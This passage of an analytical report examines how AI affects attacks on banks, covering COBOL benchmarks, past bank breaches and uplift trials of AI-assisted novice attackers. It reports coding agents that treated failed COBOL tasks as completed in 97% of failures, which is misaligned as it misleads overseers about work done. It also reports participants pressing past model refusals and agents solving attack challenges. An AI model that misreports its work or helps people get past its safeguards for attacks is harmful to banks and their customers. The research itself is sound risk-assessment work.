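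Obscurity also hurts the bank, because outside researchers cannot find and report flaws in code they never see. But the bank has the code and most attackers do not, so if AI makes COBOL easier to read, the bank can use it first. This is one of the few areas in the dispute where a defender starts with a clear advantage, provided it has staff who can judge the model's output.

### How well models handle COBOL

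A language model learns a programming language from examples, and public examples of COBOL code are scarce because companies keep most of it private. For *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub, the largest public store of code, and found 40,829 distinct COBOL files worth keeping. After they used a model to repair broken programs, they had 31,492 files that compiled, meaning they could be translated into a form a computer can run. These files came to 38.4 million tokens. StarCoder2, an open coding model from 2024, learned from at least 3.3 trillion tokens of code in all languages, about 86,000 times as much.

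With so few examples, models use conventions from other languages. *COBOLAssist* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined 980 compiler errors in AI-written COBOL. In 17.2% of them, the model had misused a function, for instance by writing a remainder calculation the way other languages do. An older study of human COBOL programmers had not recorded this kind of error. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds that some features of COBOL have no close equivalent in other languages, such as its decimal arithmetic and the way some variables get a starting value automatically. A model therefore cannot simply apply what it learned from Java or Python.

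Models explain COBOL better than they write it, but the scores depend heavily on the test. In 2025, Lei and colleagues used a pair of models to explain single COBOL functions. Another AI model gave the explanations 6.01 out of 10, against 5.57 for a simpler method. One of the pair could take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, too few for many COBOL files.

In *LegacyCodeBench*, Nikita and Thiyagarajan (2026) used a stricter method. They had models document 200 COBOL programs, picked out statements about what each program does, and ran the programs to check whether those statements were true. General-purpose models scored 86–90%.

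Multiple-choice tests can make a model look better than it is. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on public COBOL code that calculates payments for Medicare, the American health insurance programme. Given about 32,000 tokens of material, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.4% of questions correctly when it could choose from a list of answers. Without the list it scored 62.3%, and this fell to 32.0% when the material grew to 512,000 tokens. The drop matters for security because someone looking for an unknown flaw has no list of answers and may have a lot of code to read.

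The same researchers also tested models on private COBOL code from IBM. Even with the list, the models scored 73–90%, compared with over 98% for several models on the Medicare code. The IBM questions may have been harder. The models may also have been trained on the Medicare code, and if so, results on public code would overstate how well a model reads a bank's code.

Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* describes a test in which Anthropic's coding tool left out conditions and attributed some business rules to the wrong place. An average score can hide such mistakes. Rosenbaum is a co-founder of Swimm, which sells a competing way to understand old code, so Swimm had an interest in finding faults. Still, in a program that decides whether to release a payment, one missing condition can change the meaning of everything else.

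Writing COBOL has been much harder for models. The usual test, COBOLEval, has 146 short programming tasks. On its first attempt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced code that compiled 41.8% of the time and solved 16.4% of the tasks. When the COBOLAssist experiment gave the model the compiler's error messages and let it try again, its code compiled 95.89% of the time but solved only 29.45% of the tasks.

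Models do better at COBOL when they are trained on more of it. Dau and colleagues trained COBOL-Coder on the GitHub files and a much larger set of programs translated from Java. Although the model is fairly small, it solved 49.33% of the COBOLEval tasks. It scored 4.35% on a harder test. Developers can therefore partly make up for the scarcity of public code by generating artificial examples, though these will not contain a bank's own conventions.

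Newer models also struggled when the tasks looked more like real maintenance. Factory, a company that sells coding agents, built Legacy-Bench, a set of hundreds of tasks in old programming languages. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed 34.8% of the COBOL tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.1%, while the leading models scored over 70% on well-known benchmarks in modern languages. Many COBOL errors were silent. In one payroll task, an agent deducted $275 for health insurance instead of $125, and 24 of the 29 tests still passed. In 97% of all failures, the agent treated the task as successfully completed.

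Translation gives better results, at least out of COBOL. COBOL-Coder solved 83.91% of short tasks when translating from COBOL to Java, which required it to understand COBOL, but only 34.93% in the other direction, which required it to write COBOL. Entin and colleagues improved translation from COBOL to C by generating tests for each program and showing the model which ones its translation failed, so that it could correct the errors. Their method beat earlier ones by at least 12% on 319 programs. But Tchourakov and colleagues found that translation out of COBOL rarely worked on larger tasks that required exact file formats.

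By October 2026 the picture had changed, though not as simply as the headline scores suggest. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tested 79 models on rewriting 30 programs from one modern language into others and ten COBOL programs into Java. The score was the share of hidden tests that the new program passed. Vals AI's main tables give the overall score and the score for modern languages. Since the COBOL programs count for a quarter of the total, one can work out the rest:

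COBOL score = 4 × overall score − 3 × modern-language score

| Model | Modern languages | COBOL to Java (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.1% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.3% | 69% |

On these programs, COBOL was no longer especially difficult for most of the leading models, and several weaker ones did much better on it than on modern languages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost less than a dollar per test. But none of the 79 models scored above about 70% on the COBOL part, and dozens scored almost exactly that. This looks like a limit of the test, perhaps because three out of ten programs were impossible for any model to get right. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that has revised tests.

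The difference between April's 34.8% and October's 70% doesn't show that models doubled their skill in six months. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69% on Vals AI's benchmark, though it belongs to the same generation as Claude Opus 4.6, which did badly on Legacy-Bench. The two benchmarks are also scored differently. The payroll program with the wrong deduction passed 24 of its 29 tests, which would earn 83% under Vals AI's method but counts as a failure on Legacy-Bench. GPT-5.5 completed the one COBOL modernisation task in Terminal-Bench, another set of tasks for agents, in all five attempts, but one task is weak evidence.

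However, the gap between models' skill in old and modern languages is narrowing. GPT-4o could not reliably write a short COBOL program that compiled, but current models can translate several whole programs into Java. Tchourakov and colleagues also see the gap narrowing and expect this to continue. Banks that rely on models being bad at COBOL are therefore losing that protection. No one has publicly tested whether models can follow a system of millions of lines, in which one program's meaning depends on hundreds of others.

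### From maintaining code to attacking it

None of these results is evidence that a model can successfully attack a bank. In the maintenance tests, the model received the source code or a clear instruction, and in most of them it could run programs any number of times without anyone trying to stop it. An attacker has to get into the bank's systems, work with partial information, avoid notice and gain something of value from a flaw.

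The two abilities are related, though. The ESRB observes that developers trained the new models to write good code, and that the models became good at finding weaknesses without being trained to. Better COBOL skills would probably also make a model better at finding flaws in COBOL. The studies above did not measure how large that improvement would be.

No public evaluation appears to have tested how well a model can attack the kind of core banking software that banks run. The closest substitutes are limited. Lei and colleagues included a sample banking application that IBM publishes for developers, but they only asked models to explain it. Legacy-Bench has financial settlement tasks, but it imitates the mainframe's own software instead of running it. Banco de España concluded in spring 2026 that there was no evidence of an immediate threat to the whole financial system from models such as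 Mythos, but it had only Anthropic's announcements as evidence and did not examine old systems separately.

A direct test would use an isolated copy of an old core banking system and a newer system that does the same job. Testers of similar skill would examine both for the same length of time, some with AI and some without. If AI helped no more on the old system than on the new one, age would not explain banks' exposure to AI-assisted attacks. The organisers would need to run the test with and without access to the source code, since the argument from obscurity depends on whether attackers can see it, and to count false alarms as well as real flaws. They would also need to keep the normal access controls in place for part of the test, so that it measures the bank's exposure as well as flaws in the code.

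Supervisors could approach the question from the other side, with records of real security incidents. They would need to know how many old and new systems banks have, as well as where the incidents began:

relative risk = (incidents per old system) ÷ (incidents per new system)

Suppose a group of banks has 200 unsupported systems and 800 supported ones, and that 8 of 20 break-ins in a year begin in the unsupported ones. Most break-ins then begin in supported systems, but the rate is 4% for unsupported systems and 1.5% for supported ones, so an unsupported system is about 2.7 times as likely to be the starting point. To see whether AI raises the relative risk of older systems, supervisors would have to compare that ratio before and after attackers began using the new models. They would also need to account for what each system does, because attackers may prefer systems that handle money, whatever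 their age.

Some of the evidence may already exist in private. JPMorganChase has been able to test its own systems with Mythos Preview since April. Core providers could run similar tests on products that many small banks share. If they published the number of serious flaws per million lines for old and new code separately, without describing the flaws, outsiders could begin to compare the two.

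## What limited past attacks on banks

How much AI adds to the threat to banks depends partly on whether attackers have been limited mostly by a lack of technical skill or by something else, such as the difficulty of getting the money out. Court papers, official inquiries and regulators' statements describe a handful of large attacks in enough detail to compare these limits. AI played no known part in these attacks, though officials have hinted that it did in the most recent one. The intruders often got in by ordinary means, and institutions other than the victim did much to limit the damage.

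### Two campaigns to steal money

From 2013, a criminal gang broke into more than 100 financial institutions in 40 countries and stole about €1 billion, according to the European Banking Federation's *EBF helps global police probe into ‘Carbanak’ bank robberies* (2018). The gang is known as Carbanak, after one of the programs it wrote. It attached its software to emails that seemed to come from real companies and sent them to bank employees. *Malware Mastermind Arrested* (Riehle, 2018) explains that this gave the gang access to the banks' internal networks, where it infected the servers that control cash machines.

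Carbanak is the best evidence that technical skill was scarce. One gang was behind all these break-ins, using tools it had developed over several years, and it targeted almost every bank in Russia, according to DW's *Spain catches cybercriminal 'mastermind'* (2018). Few other criminals of the time seem to have managed anything similar. But once the gang had its software, it could reuse it on one bank after another, so the scarcity of skill probably limited the number of such gangs more than the number of banks each gang could rob.

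The total averages roughly €10 million per institution over five years, a small loss for most banks but a large sum for a gang. Someone had to collect the money from the cash machines, and the gang then had to hide where it came from. OCCRP's *Billion-dollar Cybercrime Syndicate Leader Arrested* (2018) quotes Europol, the EU's police agency, as saying that the profits went through cryptocurrencies and prepaid cards into luxury cars and houses. Spanish police arrested the leader in March 2018, with help from Europol, the FBI and authorities in Romania, Belarus and Taiwan. These accounts describe employees opening emails, which can happen even at a bank with the newest systems. They don't identify old banking software as a cause.

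In February 2016, attackers inside the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh keeps a dollar account. The instructions went over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, and looked genuine because they came from Bangladesh Bank's own system. The attackers asked for $951 million, according to the American indictment cited in Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide* (2021). They got $81 million, or 8.5% of what they asked for.

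In the Bangladesh Bank theft, about $850 million never left New York. The BBC's *The Lazarus heist* describes how staff in Bangladesh restarted a faulty printer and found urgent messages from the New York Fed about the payment instructions. Journalists later found that a word in the receiving branch's address happened to match a name on a sanctions list, so the New York Fed held many of the payments for review. Another $20 million reached Sri Lanka, where the receiving bank stopped it.

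The remaining $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines that someone had opened in false names nine months earlier. From there it passed through other accounts, a money-transfer business and casino junkets (companies that bring in gamblers). Most of it was still missing when the U.S. Department of Justice filed a criminal complaint in 2018. The difficulty of moving the money limited the theft, even though the attackers had prepared for it in advance.

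Moving the money doesn't explain why the theft took so long. According to the complaint, the attackers were researching banks in Bangladesh by October 2014 and were inside the central bank's network by March 2015. They didn't reach its SWIFT system until 29 January 2016, days before the transfers, although the Philippine accounts had been ready since May 2015. In those ten months they may have lacked some technical skill or still been learning how the bank made payments. They may also have been busy with other intrusions. One of their failed logins used the name of a South American currency exchange, which the FBI took for a mistake by people running several intrusions at once.

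The attackers were capable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the theft to a team sponsored by the North Korean government that also broke into several other banks between 2015 and 2018 and tried to steal at least $1 billion in all. Yet the team broke into one Philippine bank but made no fraudulent transfers there, and it failed to get into the defence company Lockheed Martin. The charges remain allegations, since the accused programmer had returned to North Korea years before prosecutors announced them.

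According to the complaint, the attackers carried out the theft by sending instructions through the system the bank itself used for payments. A newer core banking system would not have stopped them, but a second check on unusual payments might have.

### Known flaws left open

In 2017 attackers stole personal data on at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau that keeps records on borrowers for banks and other lenders. The fullest official account is *Data Protection* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress.

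On 8 March 2017, a US government team published a warning about a flaw in widely used software for building websites. Two days later, unknown people found the flaw in the Equifax site where consumers dispute errors in their records. They got in with a ready-made exploit from an unknown source. The data theft began on 13 May and went on for about 76 days before Equifax noticed.

Equifax had passed the warning on to its staff, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have installed the patch never received it. A scan a week later also missed the flaw. Equifax had a device for inspecting network traffic, but a certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, so encrypted traffic went through unchecked. Because the company hadn't separated its databases, attackers who came in through one website reached 48 unrelated databases.

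The Equifax breach required little rare skill. The flaw was public, someone else had written the exploit, and Equifax had 66 days between the warning and the first theft of data. The ESRB worries that AI will cut the time needed to write an exploit to hours, but in 2017 people were already looking for this flaw within two days. Faster attackers would have made little difference because Equifax did not know it was exposed, but better tools for finding its own unpatched systems could have helped it a great deal.

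The majority staff of the House Oversight Committee concluded in December 2018 that Equifax's dispute site belonged to a system dating from the 1970s, and that the age and complexity of the company's technology made it harder to secure. The flaw was in much newer software that the company had added to the old system. GAO's account does not establish how much the old system and the newer software each contributed to the breach, and it relies on documents and interviews from Equifax that GAO did not verify independently.

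Attackers may have used a known flaw again in November 2023 at ICBC Financial Services, the New York firm through which China's largest bank trades and settles US government bonds. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's data so that attackers can demand payment. Resecurity's *ICBC Ransomware Attack Strikes at the Heart of the Global Financial Order* quotes a newspaper report that the US Treasury linked the break-in to products from Citrix, a software company that had issued patches about a month earlier. If the Treasury was right, the attackers again needed only a victim that was slow to install a fix.

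The firm disconnected its affected systems. Finadium, citing the Financial Times, reports that Bank of New York Mellon, which settled the firm's trades, also cut its electronic connection to the firm until an outside company could certify that it was safe. *Suspected Russian hackers disrupted the market in U.S. Treasuries* (Lim, 2023) describes how the firm, for a time, sent settlement details by messenger on a USB stick. The disruption did not spread to the parent bank. According to the firm's statement in The DESK's *Impact of ICBC hack on trading US Treasuries*, its business and email systems ran independently of the rest of the group.

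The effect on the market was visible but hard to measure. The value of government bonds that traders had promised as collateral but failed to deliver rose from $25.5 billion to $62.2 billion in a day. That was the highest figure since March, so the market had coped with as much earlier that year.

The firm itself took far longer to recover and did not bring its books up to date until 1 March 2024, nearly four months after the attack, according to Banking Dive. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, named inadequate preparation among the causes, according to Reuters' *SEC settles with ICBC unit over ransomware attack, imposes no fine* (2024). Neither the SEC nor the firm has said publicly whether old systems slowed the recovery.

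The attackers who hit Equifax and ICBC Financial Services did not need to get a fraudulent payment past another bank, so the checks that saved most of Bangladesh's money could not have helped either company.

### One supplier, many banks

On 31 July 2024, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's retail payment systems, announced that it had cut off C-Edge Technologies, a supplier to small banks, after a suspected ransomware attack. According to NPCI's *Interruption in retail payments* (2024), the aim was to protect the wider payment system, which customers of C-Edge's banks would be unable to use while C-Edge was cut off. Nearly 300 banks went offline. They were about a fifth of India's cooperative and regional rural banks, according to Reuters' *Small Indian banks back online after ransomware attack, payments authority says*, but KPMG (2024) estimates that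 they handled only 0.5–1% of the country's payment volume.

The banks were back online the next day, after an outside auditor found that the damage was confined to systems in C-Edge's data centre and had not reached the banks' own (NPCI, 2024). Customers therefore lost service partly because of NPCI's defensive response. NPCI accepted a day's disruption at 300 banks to avoid worse damage, and it could do so with little harm because the banks were small.

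KPMG thinks the attackers may have come in through a badly configured server at one of C-Edge's partners. If so, 300 banks went offline because of a mistake that none of them could have fixed. The published accounts don't give the age of any system involved, but they do show the danger of many small banks renting their systems from the same provider.

An attack in Brazil a year later required even less skill. C&M Software connects smaller financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems. At the end of June 2025, thieves used that connection to take money from several of its clients, and one of them, BMP, lost about R$541 million ($100 million). São Paulo police arrested a C&M employee and said he had sold the thieves his login for about R$15,000. The central bank ordered C&M to disconnect its clients, and a court froze R$270 million in an account that had received stolen money.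 The thieves bought access that other attackers have had to work for, and the police did not say that old software played any part in the theft.

Both suppliers increased the scale of the attack. Without a shared supplier, an attacker would have needed a way into each of 300 Indian banks to disrupt them all. The difficulty of attacking a small bank may therefore depend less on the bank itself than on the least secure company that connects it to other institutions.

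### Two cases from November 2026

Bank SinoPac in Taiwan lost a little over $1 million through its new online banking system, a small sum compared with the other cases. The bank said that outside hackers had exploited a supplier's security settings to make transfers from hundreds of customers' accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Bank SinoPac Says Supplier Settings Enabled NT$41.76 Million in Unauthorized Transfers* (2026). Taiwan's financial regulator also blamed the supplier's settings, and some of the suspicious money is frozen because the thieves did not move it out in time, according to a Taiwanese news report, 三立新聞網's *永豐銀遭駭！金管會：僅為爭議交易個案 無涉前端登入* (2026).

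An executive at KPMG's Taiwanese firm told Taiwan's Central News Agency that, in the country's past incidents, the risk had often been greatest in systems that had run for many years and in those that had just gone live (中央社, *KPMG：網銀防駭 首要補強交易授權防線*, 2026). Old systems may have unpatched flaws, while the staff of a new one may not yet understand its security settings. This is a consultant's impression without figures, but it is a useful warning for banks under pressure to replace old technology quickly, because a new system may at first be riskier than the one it replaces.

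The attacks in Ghana were much larger, and little about them is certain yet. On 27 November, customers of several banks could not use mobile banking or make transfers. Greig (2026) reports in *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions* that the incidents affected dozens of banks, and that the central bank had seen no sign that anyone had compromised customers' deposits. Parts of the payment system were still down on 2 December. The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper, reports in *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026) that the affected channels normally carry about GH¢91 billion ($7.7 billion) a month, or roughly $250 million a day.

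The Bank of Ghana lowered the daily limits on bank accounts and mobile wallets, and set the first limits for the agents who handle mobile money. These limits reduce what an intruder could take, but they also restrict honest customers. The governor spoke of "agent swarm" attacks, but the central bank has not confirmed that the attackers used AI, according to The New Statesman's *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026). A government task force has about a week from 30 November to report on what happened.

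### The constraints compared

The table groups the cases by the factor that seems to have most affected how far the attackers got. In the two attacks through shared suppliers, that factor helped the attackers, because a single point of entry gave them access to many institutions.

| What mattered most | Case | What else mattered | Part played by old technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Carbanak, 2013–18 | Moving the money | None reported |
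| Moving the money | Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Perhaps knowledge of the bank's procedures | None reported |
| Access | Equifax, 2017 | Databases not separated | Made the company harder to secure |
| Access | ICBC Financial Services, 2023 | Partners cut their connections | Not known |
| Access | Bank SinoPac, 2026 | Moving the money | None: the system was new |
| Shared supplier | C-Edge, 2024 | Payments body isolated the supplier | Not known |
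| Shared supplier | C&M Software, 2025 | Access bought from an employee | None reported |
| Not yet known | Ghana, 2026 | Lower limits on transfers | Not yet known |

Some of these labels are debatable. Carbanak could be labeled "moving the money" instead, since the gang entered 100 banks and took €10 million from each, so something other than skill probably limited it. Knowledge of the bank's procedures isn't listed first in any row, perhaps because outsiders can rarely observe what attackers knew. Investigators can recover the attackers' software, but they can't easily find out how well the attackers understood a bank's approval rules.

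Old technology clearly played a part in only one of the eight cases. This is only weak evidence that attackers usually get in some other way, because investigators tracing how attackers got in have little reason to record the age of every system. Old technology may also have slowed detection or recovery at firms that didn't report it.

### What the public record leaves out

Firms choose much of what the public learns about attacks on them. ICBC Financial Services settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Several Ghanaian banks first blamed their outages on maintenance, according to The New Statesman's *Ghanaian banks face service outages amid cyberattack investigations* (2026). That may have been true for some of them, in which case the attack was smaller than it looks. In India, KPMG dates NPCI's first notice of the C-Edge attack to 26 July, five days before the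 public announcement. Jha (2024), in *Ransomware attack disrupts co-op banking; 200 banks affected*, complained that India's central bank had stayed silent.

Sometimes the victim of a breach does not know about it at first. Central Banking's *Bank of Korea reveals staff data was hacked this year* (2026) reports that a contractor waited a month to tell the Bank of Korea that hackers had obtained personal details of the bank's employees.

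Official counts depend on reporting rules. By 1 December, nine Taiwanese banks had told the regulator of online thefts from 13 customers, worth almost NT$2 million, but the police had different figures. 三立新聞網's *13人中招近200萬！網銀盜轉再添樂天商銀 金管會：不改標準但盯漏報* (2026) reports that the regulator sets no minimum sum for reporting and lets banks judge each case, though it can penalise them later for failing to report. News roundups are even less reliable as counts. A Turkish one, Haberler's *Dünyanın dört bir yanında banka hesaplarına siber saldırı! Milyonlarca dolar çalındı* (2026), listed confirmed thefts in Taiwan alongside an alleged attack in France.

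Failed attacks are even harder to see, because most banks that catch an intruder early have no reason to announce it. The intrusion at the Philippine bank, which lost no money, became public because the FBI found similar software there while investigating the theft from Bangladesh.

Almost every attacker in the record had already got in, so it is hard to judge from the record whether skill was scarce. The famous cases are useful for learning what limits capable attackers, but they provide little evidence of how many others would attack if they could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 groups want to rob a bank. Lack of skill stops 900 of them, and five of the 100 that get in get away with money. Anyone who studies those five thefts will find that all the thieves had enough skill and that their main difficulty was moving the money, even though lack of skill stopped most of the groups.

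### Which constraints AI might ease

Technical skill is the limit that AI is most likely to ease. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. In the invented example above, such help would matter most to the 900 groups that cannot get in. It would have mattered less to the North Korean team, though it might have shortened the ten months the team spent inside Bangladesh Bank before reaching the payment system.

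AI might also help attackers get into banks, but they already did this well without it. Carbanak got into more than 100 institutions by email, and the thieves in Brazil paid an insider. Because such methods already work well, AI would help mainly by letting attackers try more targets. AI is a greater concern where attackers must find a flaw before the owner patches it.

There is much less evidence on how AI affects attackers' knowledge of a bank's procedures. A model can explain how payments work in general, but so can a textbook. A particular bank's limits, approval steps and habits are mostly private, and no public study has measured whether AI helps an outsider learn them.

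No one has publicly shown that AI makes it easier to move large sums out of the banking system. Moving the money takes accounts to receive it, people willing to use them, and enough time before another bank asks questions. In the Bangladesh case, the attackers had accounts ready and could do almost anything inside the victim's payment system, yet they got less than a tenth of what they tried to take. It is not obvious that better code would have changed the New York Fed's decision to hold the payments.

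When banks share a supplier, any help AI gives attackers with skill or access could do more damage, although the sharing itself is not a limit that AI could ease. If AI doubled an attacker's chance of getting into one small bank, the expected damage would double from a low level. Doubling the chance of getting into a company that serves 300 banks would add far more expected damage.

One constraint can also limit how much attackers gain when another is eased. If AI allowed 300 of the 1,000 imaginary groups to get in instead of 100, and one in 20 still got money out, there would be 15 thefts instead of five. But the groups might all depend on the same few money launderers. If the launderers could handle only eight thefts a year, thefts would rise only to eight, however good the groups' software became. Nobody has published an estimate of that capacity for real criminals, so we can't tell from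 the record which result is more realistic.

Attackers who want data or disruption don't face this limit in the same way. Those who stole Equifax's records didn't need to make fraudulent payments, and those who locked ICBC Financial Services' systems could demand payment from the victim. If AI mainly gives attackers more skill and access, it should increase extortion, data theft and outages sooner than it increases thefts on the scale attempted in Bangladesh.

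## How much AI adds to an attacker's skill

Most attackers in the public record got in, so we can't tell from it how many others failed for lack of skill. In a controlled trial, the organisers see everyone who fails. They ask volunteers to carry out a simulated attack, give some of them AI, and compare the two groups' results. In a trial for the British government that ended in January 2026, novices with AI chatbots did better than those without, but the difference was hard to distinguish from chance. Five months later, the research organisation that ran the trial reported that newer AI agents could solve every challenge in it in less than an hour.

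### How an uplift trial works

The organisers recruit volunteers and randomly assign some of them to use AI. The rest form a control group, which attempts the same tasks with ordinary tools such as a search engine. With enough volunteers, random assignment makes the two groups similar in skill, patience and anything else that might affect the result, so a large difference in their results is most likely due to AI. If volunteers chose their own group, the more enthusiastic ones might pick AI and do better because of their enthusiasm rather than the AI.

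An early study at Meta shows why researchers should randomize whether participants work with or without AI first. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), 62 Meta employees spent an hour on a simulated attack without AI, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 model. Half were experts in attacking systems, and the rest had technical jobs but no security expertise. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because everyone worked without AI first, the novices may have improved just from practice. Some participants were also late for meetings by the second hour and may have rushed. If the order had been random, practice and hurry would have affected the results with and without AI about equally.

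AI may help beginners and specialists in different ways, so organisers often sort volunteers into skill tiers and compare people within each tier. Completion, the share of people who finish the whole task, matters most for a real attack. If hardly anyone finishes, organisers learn little from completion, so they also count how many steps each person gets through. Someone who gets two steps further before getting stuck has still failed the task. The time taken is most useful for judging skilled people, who might have finished without AI.

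These trials are harder to run than drug trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI's effect on people, some of them in cybersecurity. One expected cheating by the control group to be a much bigger problem than in medicine, because volunteers who aren't given a drug usually can't get it elsewhere, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Such cheating makes AI look less useful than it is. If a quarter of the control group secretly used AI and gained as much from it as everyone else, a real uplift of 24 percentage points would be measured as 18. Some organisers lend out restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end so that participants who cheated can admit it and have their results dropped.

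There is also no placebo, so volunteers know whether they have AI. Those who do may try harder because they expect it to work, which could distort a measurement of the model's ability alone. This matters less for estimating risk, since real attackers also know they have AI and may keep going for longer.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. The Meta experts, for example, did slightly worse with the model.

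### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them had AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

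The volunteers attempted three attack chains, one each in network operations, operating system weaknesses, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must exploit a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden token. The volunteers used the models as chatbots, so they had to decide what to ask, judge the answer and carry out the next step themselves.

Across skill tiers, AI generally had no statistically significant effect on completing a whole chain. On the easiest chain, novices with AI completed it at a rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains.

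RAND's result on the harder chains is good evidence that chatbots in 2025 couldn't take a novice all the way through a difficult attack, but it doesn't show that they were no help along the way. If nobody finishes a task with or without AI, the measured uplift is zero, even if AI helped everyone reach the second-to-last step.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it helped with every later task. If real attackers respond the same way, chatbots would increase the number of people who start an attack and persist with it, but not necessarily the number who succeed. The researchers therefore advised companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and to keep patching known flaws.

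Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The novices' gain was not statistically significant. Comparing finishing times can also mislead because AI can change who finishes. Suppose two strong volunteers each finish in two hours without AI. With AI, two equally strong volunteers each finish in one hour, but two weaker ones also finish, in three hours each. The average is two hours in both groups, so AI seems to save no time even though it helped all four people who used it. The novices' real gain in speed could therefore be larger than RAND's figure, or smaller if only a few people finished.

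The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those who met a refusal had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards in place, and an attacker using a model without them might gain more.

Safeguards can also change during a trial. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. In a trial that runs for months, people who start late may use a different version of the model from those who start early.

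### Why an 18-point gain can be insignificant

An 18-point gain may represent only a few people. If RAND had divided its 157 participants evenly between novices and technical people, and each tier evenly between AI and no AI, each group would have had about 40 members. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain and 58% of those with AI did. That would be 16 people against about 23, a difference of about seven.

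Chance alone could produce much of a difference that small. The usual way to judge this is to calculate the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured difference would vary if someone repeated the trial many times with new volunteers:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. With the figures above:

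√[(0.40 × 0.60)/40 + (0.58 × 0.42)/40] ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from roughly −4 to +40 points. Because it includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, and AI might have made no difference. But the interval also includes a very large effect of 40 points. A finding of "no significant uplift" therefore reflects what the trial could detect and does not show that AI gave no uplift.

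More volunteers would narrow the range. If all 157 people had been novices, the same completion rates would have given an interval from about +3 to +33 points, which excludes zero. A trial would need nearly 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 40% to 58%. It would need about 1,500 in each to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point rise, as RAND saw among technical participants. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total, so many trials of this kind can detect only large effects.

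The claim that AI helped novices more than technical people is even less certain, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain gains. With about 40 people in each of the four groups, the gap between the novices' 18-point gain and the technical people's 5-point gain would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence for this claim "limited", but note that other studies have also found larger gains among less skilled people.

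### Agents overtake the trial

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a second report, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which made the first one look out of date. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

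The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, people almost never finished the harder challenges, even with up to eight hours and a leading chatbot.

The retest had no control group, but the earlier trial can serve as one. People without AI almost always failed the harder chains in that trial, and the agents in the retest solved them. The difference is large enough to be clear without a confidence interval. On these challenges, at least, AI had gone from giving a novice some help at the start to doing nearly all the work.

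These results still don't show that any novice could have done the same, because the people running the agents were researchers who had spent months on these challenges. Their expertise matters less because they gave the agents simple instructions, but a beginner would still have to install the tool, choose a target and notice when something had gone wrong. One model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every attempt started from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues see a wider danger in this, because a company that only partly repairs a system after a break-in may give the next attacker's agent a head start.

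The researchers think unskilled people can probably already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. In the past, they needed a ready-made exploit from someone more skilled, as the Equifax attackers had, but an agent can now write one on demand. However, no one defended the targets in RAND's challenges, and the researchers say useful tests will now have to include defenders.

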